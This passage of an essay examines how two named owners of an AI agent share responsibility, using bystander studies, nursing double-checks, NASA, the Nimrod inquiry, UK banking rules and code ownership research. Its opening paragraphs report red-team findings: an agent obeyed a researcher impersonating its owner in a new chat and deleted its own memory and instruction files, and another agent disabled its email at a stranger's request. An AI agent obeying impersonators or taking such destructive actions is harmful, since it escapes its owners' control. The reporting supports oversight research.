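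Agents also mistook other people for their owners. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's in an existing conversation, the agent detected the impersonation. But the same trick worked in a new private conversation, where the agent followed the researcher's orders, including one to delete the files that held its memory and instructions. Recording the owner's name in a company register would not have prevented this unless software outside the model checked who was giving the orders.

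The researchers were looking for failures, so their 11 cases can't show how common such failures are, and they didn't study dual-owner schemes. Still, the study points to a decision that two owners could easily overlook. The purpose owner decides who may give the agent orders, and the integration owner decides who can send it messages. If customer service assumes that only its own staff instruct the agent, but the platform team connects it to a chat channel open to the whole company, everyone in the company can try to give it orders.

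Shapira and colleagues ask who would be responsible for the disabled email. They consider several candidates, including the person who made the request, the owner who left access open, the developers who let the agent run any command, and the company that trained the model, but don't choose among them. The person who made the request is easy to blame if they meant harm, but someone who only wanted a message deleted could hardly have expected the agent to disable its email. The case against the owner is stronger if someone had warned them that the agent would take orders from strangers.

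## How does sharing responsibility change what people do?

People may be slower to act on a warning when they know that someone else has received it too, which psychologists call the bystander effect. If this effect applies to the owners of AI agents, adding a second owner could make the first less careful, even if the company has divided their duties clearly.

### The seizure experiment

In the best-known study of the effect, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had New York University students sit alone in small rooms and talk over an intercom about college life. All the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and, a few minutes later, began to stammer, begged for help and choked. Darley and Latané changed only how many other people the student believed could hear the seizure.

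| Who the student thought could hear | Sought help before the seizure ended | Ever sought help | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other person | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four other people | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané suggested that a lone listener feels the whole duty to help, while a listener with company feels only part of it and may also assume that someone else has already gone. They called this "diffusion of responsibility". It concerns what people feel, unlike the diffusion that logicians study.

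The percentages are for one particular student, but a victim needs help from only one person. If both listeners in the middle row had been real students who decided separately, the chance that at least one of them sought help in time would have been 1 − 0.38² = 86%, about the same as with a lone listener. With five real listeners, it would have been 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%. On these figures, extra bystanders would have made almost no difference to the victim's chance of getting help. The comparison included only 52 students, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that a retailer that sends weekend alerts to both owners of its refund agent might get roughly the same protection as it would from alerting one.

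### When do people act anyway?

Later research found that the effect is real but smaller and less consistent than the seizure experiment suggests. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 105 results from more than 7,700 participants, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker among people who knew each other and in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because danger makes it obvious that something is wrong.

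Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied how bystanders behave outside the laboratory, using security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present. This is compatible with Darley and Latané's findings, because each person in a larger crowd can be less likely to help even though it is more likely that someone will.

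An agent's owners usually know each other, which should help. But an alert that refunds have tripled is more ambiguous than a street fight, because it might mean that the agent has a fault or that a popular kettle is breaking. The alert would also probably arrive as a message. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam found in 2002 that people were more likely to answer an emailed question sent to them alone than one sent to five people. People who were emailed alone also gave longer and more helpful answers.

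An experiment that Thomas Moriarty published in 1975 suggests that naming owners can help. Moriarty staged thefts of a portable radio on a New York beach. When the radio's owner had asked someone nearby to watch it, 19 of 20 people tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 of 20 when the owner had not asked. Giving someone a title such as "technical owner" is similar to making that request, as long as somebody tells them they hold it. Research on "social loafing", the tendency to put in less effort on a shared task, is consistent with this. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed 78 studies in 1993 and found that people loaf less when others can evaluate their individual contributions.

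A dual-owner scheme mostly gives people separate jobs, so bystander research applies to only part of it. Nobody at the retailer would expect customer service to renew the payment system's credentials. The risk that nobody acts is greatest for tasks that either owner could do but neither has a particular duty to do, such as answering a Saturday alert or switching the agent off. For example, Microsoft's sponsors and technical owners can both disable an agent, so each could leave it to the other.

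### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. This is more like sharing ownership of an AI agent than overhearing a seizure on an intercom is, because both nurses are professionals with an assigned duty. A 2012 review by Zayed Alsulami and colleagues found only one randomised trial on real wards. In that trial, errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines when two nurses checked instead of one, a useful but modest gain for twice the staff.

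Alain Koyama and colleagues (2020) found 13 studies of nurses double-checking medication doses, but only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. In the studies that measured compliance, nurses double-checked between 52% and 97% of doses. No study examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that two checks are better than one.

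One reason for the disappointing results may be how nurses double-check. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "That's five millilitres, isn't it?" and the second looks and agrees. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but most of the checks were primed, and primed checks reduced errors no more than a single nurse's check did.

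A second person can help a lot in the right conditions. In a simulation by Amy Douglass and colleagues (2018), 54% of nurses working alone noticed they had the wrong vial, compared with 100% of those with a second checker. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% noticed alone and 33% noticed with a second checker. The trial was small, and nurses in a simulation may be more alert than nurses at the end of a night shift.

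The distinction between primed and independent checks matters for the $200 limit. If the platform team describes a customer who would get $240 without review and asks "Is that right?", it gives customer service an answer to agree with, and a busy manager may well say yes. It would be safer to ask first what *should* happen to that customer, then compare the reply with what the software does. Customer service would have to think about the case, and the platform team would learn something even from someone who had never seen a configuration file.

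### When a backup makes things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards can make a nuclear site less secure. He described three ways for this to happen:

- **One cause can defeat several safeguards.** Each new guard might also be a thief. If one guard in a thousand is, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one.
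- **Guards can shirk.** Each may relax because the others are watching, as in the bystander effect.
- **Managers can overcompensate.** If they believe that the site is safer, they may take risks that they would otherwise have avoided.

All three could affect an agent with two owners. A thief who wants to misuse the agent has a second account to steal. Either owner may check less because the other is checking. And customer service might let the agent pay larger refunds because it has heard that the platform team has "guardrails", without knowing what they stop.

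Two reviewers will often catch more errors than one, even if sharing the work makes each less careful. Suppose that one reviewer working alone misses 10% of errors. Two reviewers who stay just as careful, and whose mistakes are unrelated, together miss only 1%. The benefit disappears if each starts to miss about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 10%, but that would be a large drop in care. The calculation doesn't hold if both reviewers misread "$200" in the same way, because their mistakes are then related. Sagan uses theory and past cases to show that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does.

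### Managers and their AI employees

Emma Wiles of Boston University and three co-authors from Boston Consulting Group ran the experiment closest to the problem of owning an AI agent. They tested whether managers check work differently when their company treats an AI agent as a member of staff. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their organisation already listed agents on an organisation chart or workflow chart.

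The managers then had 20 minutes to review five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, in which the researchers had planted errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, and only the supposed author differed. Some read that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee reporting to them, and others that they came from Alex, a human employee reporting to them (Dunham, 2026, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). The final analysis covered 813 managers.

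Across all of them, the label made only a small difference to how many errors they caught, and it was not statistically significant. The striking results come from managers whose organisations already put agents on their charts. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a commentary that shares its title with the study, gives the figures from a version later than July's. Compared with managers in the same subgroup who thought they were checking a tool's work, those who thought they were checking an AI employee's:

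- caught 17% fewer errors (16% in the version of July 1);
- asked for further review 22 percentage points more often, up from 50%;
- assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves, and about 8 points more to the AI.

Wiles and her co-authors call this a "hot potato" effect. One manager told them about an agent named Kevin, and when there is an error, colleagues ask why Kevin made it, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* Managers who thought a human had written the drafts checked more of the work themselves and asked for less extra review, so delegation alone doesn't explain the effect.

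Some reports made the study sound more conclusive than it is. A BCG summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) reported 18% fewer errors without mentioning that the figure came from a subgroup. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) did the same.

When the researchers preregistered the study, they did not name this subgroup as their main comparison. In the public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), they planned to balance the groups by field, how often managers reviewed others' work and whether they used AI daily, but did not list organisation charts. If 23% of the 813 managers were in the subgroup, it had fewer than 190 people, or about 60 for each label. A difference of 22 percentage points would be fairly unusual by chance in groups of that size, but researchers who can divide a sample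 in several ways will sometimes find a striking subgroup.

A second difficulty is that Wiles and her co-authors assigned the labels at random but couldn't do the same with the organisation charts. Companies that list agents on their charts may differ in other ways, such as having managers who are already used to passing AI's work along, so the charts themselves might have no effect.

If the pattern is real, it needn't be irrational. Wiles and her co-authors suggest that a request for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". Krass reports that price matters too, with 98% of the control group asking for another review when it was free but only 45% when it was costly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of workers who choose how much to delegate and how carefully to check. It similarly concludes that workers with no psychological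 bias may delegate too much and check too little if checking takes effort and the company judges them only by outcomes.

A manager who shares ownership of an agent could easily pass problems to the other owner. That might be fine, since the other owner may know more about them. But Wiles and her co-authors did not observe the later reviews, so they can't say whether the extra checking made up for the errors the first manager missed. Wiles advises companies to make sure that "every agent is owned by a person" who will be held responsible if it does something wrong. This is sensible, but it concerns a single owner, and the experiment did not test it.

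### The moral crumple zone

When people share responsibility, they can pass it on to others, but one person can also get far more of the blame than they deserve. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

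One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and the reactor core partly melted. The operators had acted on what a badly designed panel showed them, but it was easy to call the accident human error.

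The person closest to a failure is sometimes partly to blame for it. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and could probably have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only one convicted.

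People may tend to judge this way even when nobody is trying to protect a company. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that merely pairing a person with an AI system leads others to place more responsibility on the person, sometimes without justification. The managers who blamed the AI employee were judging themselves, which may explain the different result. An owner may well feel less responsible for an agent while everyone else holds the owner more responsible.

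### Answering for decisions that a machine made

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI systems at work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes, and the workers demonstrated the systems as they talked. The researchers asked who made the important decision, who could challenge it, who had to explain it, and who suffered if it was wrong.

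In healthcare, the AI assisted. A radiologist could overrule it and was accountable for the diagnosis. In management, everyone was expected to follow the AI's schedule or recommendation, and anyone who didn't had to justify departing from it. Finance workers had the most awkward position, because software approved or refused loans and bankers told the customers. One banker said of those customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

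Lee and colleagues call these bankers "explainers-of-record". One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other didn't, and he had no idea why. Other bankers knew that certain bankruptcies had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but had few ways to give the system this information. Lee and colleagues call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has moved to the AI.

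The study is small, and nearly every role was in one industry, so the bankers' trouble might come from banking rather than from how their employers used AI. The researchers also spoke only to workers, not to the managers who chose the systems. But other sources raise similar concerns. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić that covered banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. That study also found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions that the workers had not made. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) warns that unless a company sets up clear accountability, the employee who relies on an AI system's wrong answer becomes responsible for it by default.

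### Which owner is likelier to take the blame?

Experts who want companies to name someone responsible are aware of this danger. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked an international panel whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles. Amit Shah, the chief executive of Instalily.ai, said that calling agents autonomous allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail.

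The article about the panel recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility stays shared. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations are in tension, because naming someone is much easier than governing a system well. This is a fair worry, though the opinions of 29 invited experts can't show how often companies name someone without governing the system well.

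When an agent has two owners, who gets blamed probably depends on who is asking. A customer with a complaint will go to the department that offers the service, so the purpose owner or their staff have to explain the agent's conduct, much as the bankers do. An internal investigation is more likely to start from logs and settings, which lead to the integration owner. In one of the Cloud Security Alliance's surveys, organisations held technical departments responsible for an agent's unintended actions about three times as often as they did business or product owners. The respondents were IT and security professionals, so they weren't simply blaming another department.

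The integration owner may therefore get more of the blame inside a company. But the purpose owner is more likely to be a crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. A technical owner can normally change a bad setting, but a sponsor in Microsoft's scheme can't, and may not understand the configuration well enough to know when to switch the agent off.

One exception is a platform engineer who builds exactly the limit that customer service asked for and is blamed because the logs show the setting under the engineer's name. The engineer had control over the limit but not the knowledge to use it. A customer service representative who has never heard of the limit may be in a worse position than either owner, because the representative will have to answer the phone when 900 customers receive letters asking them to return $160 each.

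### Two named owners or one?

Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI agent is safer with two named owners than with one. Darley and Latané's students had no assigned roles. The nurses did, but both checked the same dose, whereas an agent's owners are supposed to do different things. Wiles and her co-authors changed the label on the work but not how many people owned it, and Lee and colleagues did not compare ownership schemes.

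An experiment on divided ownership wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give managers and engineers a fictional agent's written policy and settings, with three types of planted error: a bad rule in the policy, a technical fault in the settings, and a limit defined differently in the policy and the software. Some agents would have a single owner, while others would have one owner for the policy and another for the settings. Each agent would get the same total hours of attention to keep the comparison fair. Later, the researchers would send an ambiguous alert and time how long it took anyone to respond.

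Two owners would probably find more of the errors that take their own expertise to spot. The bystander studies suggest that they might take longer to answer the alert if it went to both of them with no instructions about who should respond. The existing research gives little basis for guessing what would happen with the mismatched limit, because in nearly all of it one person could have seen the whole problem alone.

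## What happened when other fields divided authority between two roles?

Space agencies, air forces, banks and software companies have divided authority over complicated systems for decades. Some rewrote their rules after a disaster, and had to decide who could overrule whom and who would answer for anything neither role covered. These organizations don't divide authority in quite the same way as a dual-owner scheme, so each comparison needs some care.

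### Programme managers and technical authorities at NASA

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had hit a wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers declined to get them. Foam had broken off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat it as routine, as it had treated the damaged seals that Vaughan studied after *Challenger*.

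The people who judged such risks also had to keep the shuttle on schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report called the shuttle programme's managers and engineers "clearly overconfident". Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", as the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported.

The board therefore asked NASA for a technical authority independent of the programme. According to the text that Spaceflight Now published, this authority would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole system and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so the programme would not control its budget.

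NASA adopted its current scheme after a short-lived first version. One line of authority runs from the Administrator, who heads the agency, down to the programme and project managers, who answer for cost, schedule and results. A separate line contains three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine, as NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* adds that the two lines are financially and organisationally separate.

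At NASA, a project manager can't waive a technical requirement over the objection of the authority that owns it, but that authority can't take over the project. If they disagree, they present their views together to the next level up in each chain of authority. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the Administrator, according to NASA training slides. NASA's project rules leave the project manager responsible for the safe conduct and outcome of the whole project. This makes the manager something like a residual owner, who answers for anything the written division of duties leaves unassigned.

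There is limited evidence that the scheme works, although it has lasted a long time. In 2005, the task group that checked whether NASA was ready to fly the shuttle again concluded that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. But the new authority had barely started work by then, and seven members of the group added a separate statement criticising NASA's leadership. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) calls the separation of the two lines of authority the cornerstone of NASA's structure but does not measure its effect on safety.

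NASA has also reviewed the scheme itself. Its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that the agency considered narrowing the authorities' scope but left it unchanged after weighing comments. NASA also kept the authorities' independent funding and decided to clarify their roles and improve the procedure for dissent. Its governance handbook, *NPD 1000.0C* (2023), clarified technical authority again, two decades after the accident.

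The shuttle's record can't show whether the technical authority made flights safer. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after *Columbia*. If the risk had not changed, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been (111/113)²² = 68%. NASA also made other changes at the same time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had asked for an independent safety programme and a reorganised integration office along with the technical authority. NASA also set up a centre for independent engineering tests (NASA, 2004) and fitted cameras and a sensor boom to look for damage. The boom may have done more for safety than any change in who reports to whom.

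For AI agents, the most useful part of NASA's scheme is that the people who want to launch can't waive the limits. But an integration owner is not a technical authority in NASA's sense, because the platform team builds the refund agent's connections and may want to launch it as much as customer service does. A company can therefore have two owners, neither of them independent. A closer match would be a third person who owns the company's standard for payment limits and can refuse to waive it.

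NASA's dissent procedure is a good way to settle disputes that people know they have, but it would have done little for the refund agent, whose owners thought they agreed. The hazard analysis that the board wanted is closer to what the retailer needed, because someone doing it would have to think about the limit and the retries together.

### The Nimrod and its duty holders

On September 2, 2006, a British surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The design had become dangerous in stages. One hot duct dated from about 1969 and another from about 1979, and mid-air refuelling, which could make a tank overflow, became a permanent feature in about 1989. As with the refund agent's timeouts, retries and limit, the combination was far more dangerous than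 any one part.

The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that should have caught the problem. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, wrote it. A project team at the ministry managed the work, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found serious failings by all three. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ never clarified its own role and approved the work without reading the reports. The project team gave the job to someone fairly junior and did too little to involve the people who flew the aircraft. Each organisation could assume that another had done the careful thinking.

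Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, also criticised years of reorganisation and cuts that had diluted responsibility for airworthiness by spreading it across many posts and bodies. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including those for a new regulator and what he called "an entirely new Duty Holder structure".

A duty holder is a named commander with personal responsibility for the risk to life from the flying under their command. There are three levels. The delivery duty holder is often the commander of an air station, the operating duty holder is a more senior officer, and the senior duty holder is normally the head of the service. Each must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who can't do so must refer the problem to a superior or stop the flying.

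A separate person, the type airworthiness authority, is responsible for the airworthiness of that type of aircraft and advises the duty holders about it. This is normally an engineer in the ministry's procurement organisation, who can refuse to vouch for the design but can't order anyone to fly. The commander can't declare a doubtful design sound, but can ground an aircraft even if the engineer considers it safe. The commander still owns the risk of flying, including risks that come from the design.

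At the retailer, this would make the head of customer service answer for every way the refund agent could lose money, including through the payment settings. The platform head would have to give accurate advice about what the software does, including how it applies the limit. For example, customer service would have to ask what the $200 limit applies to, and the platform team would have to answer correctly.

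Most of the evidence from aviation is about whether the ministry carried out the reforms. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* presents the new regulator's account of its progress in 2012 alongside the panel's comments. This can't show how many accidents the duty holders prevented, because fatal accidents are rare and the ministry also changed its safety cases, its accident inquiries and, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), its relationship with industry. The armed forces do at least stop flying when they doubt that an aircraft is airworthy. In 2014, the Royal Air Force paused all gliding by its cadets because it couldn't be confident that the gliders were airworthy, and it took years to return part of the fleet to service.

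The idea should carry over well to agents in that it leaves no part of the risk without an owner. But that owner may be less able to judge the risk than an air station's commander, who has usually spent a career around aircraft and has engineers on the staff. The head of customer service may have neither the knowledge to question a payment setting nor anyone independent to ask. Making that person answer for the whole risk without expert help would create one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Even a well-advised owner would miss some faults. A commander in 2006 could hardly be blamed for a duct from 1969 unless there had been some reasonable way to find out about it.

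### Two bankers, one responsibility

British regulators have detailed rules for when two people share one responsibility. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began at banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability for the failures of the financial crisis. Regulators must approve the people who fill a bank's most senior functions, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager only if they can show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

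Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Both distinguish between sharing a responsibility and splitting it.

| | Shared | Split |
|---|---|---|
| What does each person answer for? | All of it | His or her part |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, on senior functions | Allowed where appropriate and justified | Not normally allowed, except for operations and technology |
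| FCA, on the responsibilities it prescribes | Not normally allowed, except in cases such as a job share or handover | Allowed where appropriate and justified, generally in larger firms and between no more than two people |
| Who would answer for the mismatched refund limit? | Both | Whoever has that part, if anyone does |

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) gives the example of two people of equal rank who jointly head a bank's wholesale division, one concentrating on shares and the other on bonds, currencies and commodities. If someone in the shares business breaks a rule, the regulator may ask both heads to show that they took reasonable steps. The regulator can consider their different specialisms when judging each head, but neither can simply reply that the shares business was the other's concern.

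Splitting a responsibility leaves more room for gaps, so the FCA's *SYSC 24 Senior managers and certification regime* requires firms that do so to allocate every part of it "without any gaps". This is sensible, but the refund agent's owners would have said they had done it, because one had the policy and the other had the settings. A list of parts looks complete to someone who hasn't thought of the missing one. Braham and van Hees's theorem about fragmentation describes the same danger more abstractly.

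As an exception to its usual rule, the Prudential Regulation Authority lets a bank split the function that covers its operations and technology. A chief operating officer and a chief information officer can share it, for example, if they are equally senior and their statements make clear what each is responsible for. The authority doesn't expect a split among more than three people. If one of them reports to another, only the more senior one can hold the function.

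Even this exception doesn't quite cover an agent with two owners. At a large bank, the head of a business area would probably own the agent's purpose, and the chief of operations would own its connections. Each holds a whole function, so they aren't sharing or splitting one. The FCA's list of prescribed responsibilities includes financial crime, whistleblowing and staff training, but not AI. Both executives' statements of responsibilities could therefore be complete without establishing who checks that the agent's settings match its policy.

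A failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank, suggests how regulators might handle divided responsibility for AI agents. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system that a sister company had built and would run. Many customers couldn't use their accounts, and the bank didn't return to normal until December. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620. Although Abarca hadn't written the software, he had a duty to ask about it, and the regulator found that he hadn't done enough to make sure the sister company was ready and had relied too readily on its assurances.

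He was also the only TSB executive the regulators fined, although he did not make the decision to go ahead alone. This fits the suspicion that inquiries into technical failures end up blaming technical managers. But one case is weak evidence, and the regulators may have had good reasons to treat the other executives differently.

Evaluations of the regime rely heavily on opinion. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individuals' behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor. The government and regulators started to review the regime in 2022 and 2023 by asking for views on its effectiveness and burden, according to the FCA's later consultation, *CP25/21*. There have been few enforcement cases against senior managers, which could mean that the managers are behaving well or that it is hard to prove they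 failed to take reasonable steps. Banks also faced new rules on capital, pay and conduct after the crisis, so the regime's effect would be difficult to isolate.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the accountability and "level of assurance" it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reports that witnesses had complained that the FCA's approach left firms with "little practical clarity" about existing rules. The law firm RPC writes in *AI in financial services* that senior managers have to show that they understand and control their systems, which is difficult if no one can explain how the AI reaches its decisions.

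The regulators replied in April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to its 2024 update on how its framework, including the senior managers' rules, applies to AI. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* notes that new standards would overlap with extensive existing rules. Even if they would, the disagreement is more about what the rules require than whether they apply. A manager can't work out from a general duty to take reasonable steps whether to read an agent's test results or only ask whether somebody else has.

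The regime is most helpful for the level above the two owners. It applies in full only to a bank's most senior people, so it would seldom reach the product manager and the engineer named in a register of agents. But it would reach the executives who divided the work between them, and the regulator would ask what those executives did to make sure the division was complete. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp also look for indirect blame at that level. Most retailers have no regulator to ask their executives that question.

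### Who wrote the faulty code?

Software companies record who made each change to their code, so researchers can count things that accident investigators have to reconstruct. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examines the 3,404 program files that made up Windows Vista, which contained more than 50 million lines of code. It uses eight measures of how Microsoft had organised the work on each file, including the number of engineers who had edited it, the number of those engineers who had since left, and the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits.

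They then tried to predict which files would be prone to failure in the six months after release, and compared these predictions with ones based on more traditional measures. In the table, precision is the share of flagged files that were prone to failure, and recall is the share of failure-prone files that the method flagged.

| Prediction based on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
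| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Measures of how the work was organised predicted failures better than any measure of the code itself. But one of the eight organisational measures was how often people had edited the file, which was also part of the measure of change. The organisational measures may therefore have predicted failures partly because they included how often a file was edited. A difficult file may also have more engineers working on it because it keeps failing, in which case assigning fewer engineers wouldn't fix it.

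Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011). They defined a minor contributor to a component as someone who had made less than 5% of the changes to it. Components with more minor contributors had more faults, both before and after release. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023) reports that this held even after Bird and colleagues controlled for the component's size, its complexity and how much it had changed.

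The most relevant finding for agents is that minor contributors to one component were often major contributors to another that depended on it, or that it depended on, as *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023) explains. They knew their own component well and had also changed the other. The head of customer service does the same when rewriting a line of the refund agent's prompt, and so does an engineer who adjusts a refund limit to stop an error message. Bird and colleagues recommend reviewing changes by minor contributors more carefully.

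Later studies at Microsoft and elsewhere found weaker or less consistent effects. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) examined Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. Files in which nobody had made more than half of the changes had six times as many bugs on average as files with a strong owner, but that comparison doesn't adjust for how much work the files needed. The number of different managers whose staff had worked on a file was only weakly related to how many bugs it had, which weakens the case for concluding from the Vista study that crossing departments causes failures.

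Greiler and colleagues also interviewed engineers. In Office, the company discouraged strong ownership, and engineers worked on many files while an expert in each area approved the changes. They worried about files where they had expected one owner and discovered several, but not about files that they knew several people were editing. The same could be true of agents. Two owners who know that they both affect the payment limit can watch for problems, whereas each of the refund agent's owners thought the limit was settled.

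Outside Microsoft the picture is mixed:

- Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, studied seven open-source systems. Even with the most favourable choice of measures, fewer than half showed a significant link between ownership and faults, and the size of a module mattered much more.
- A year later, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, did find a link in seven other projects. But it added little to what the researchers could predict from a module's size, its number of changes and its number of developers.
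- *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) reports on nine projects at Brightsquid, a software company. The number of minor contributors had only a weak link with bugs, while having a strong main owner went with better code.

An earlier study by Rahman and Devanbu linked faulty lines of code to the work of a single developer. A developer working alone may make mistakes that a colleague would have noticed. *Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that the findings may conflict partly because researchers measure ownership differently, some by counting changes and others by counting lines.

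All of these studies define owners by their work on the code, whereas an agent's owners hold a title and may never have edited anything. The studies also don't separate a policy from its settings, since nearly everyone in them was a programmer. They give some support for having one main owner for each part of an agent, and for being wary of changes by people who mainly work on another part. They provide little evidence on whether the parts should have the same owner.

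### Approvals go out of date

The Nimrod's dangerous design developed over about 20 years. An AI agent can change within an hour if its supplier updates the model, someone edits the prompt, or a colleague adds a document to the files it reads. If engineers approve an aircraft's design and check each modification, their approval stays roughly accurate between modifications, but an approval of an agent's behaviour may be out of date.

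This matters less for an agent's fixed parts. A payment limit, a set of credentials or a list of permitted tools stays the same until somebody changes it, and an owner can approve each change much as an engineer approves a new part. The refund agent's error was in one of these fixed parts, and it would have been just as visible in a review a month before the weekend. The kettle refunds, where the agent misread a complaint, would have been harder to catch through advance approval. The technical authorities and duty holders are therefore better precedents for an agent's limits than for its judgement.

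How quickly harm builds up also affects who needs the power to stop the work. NASA's procedure for dissent suits a decision that can wait for a meeting. If the refund agent lost its $144,000 evenly over 48 hours, each hour its owners spent looking for their common boss would have cost $3,000. A duty holder can stop the flying first and argue afterwards. That arrangement is more suitable for software that keeps working while people talk.

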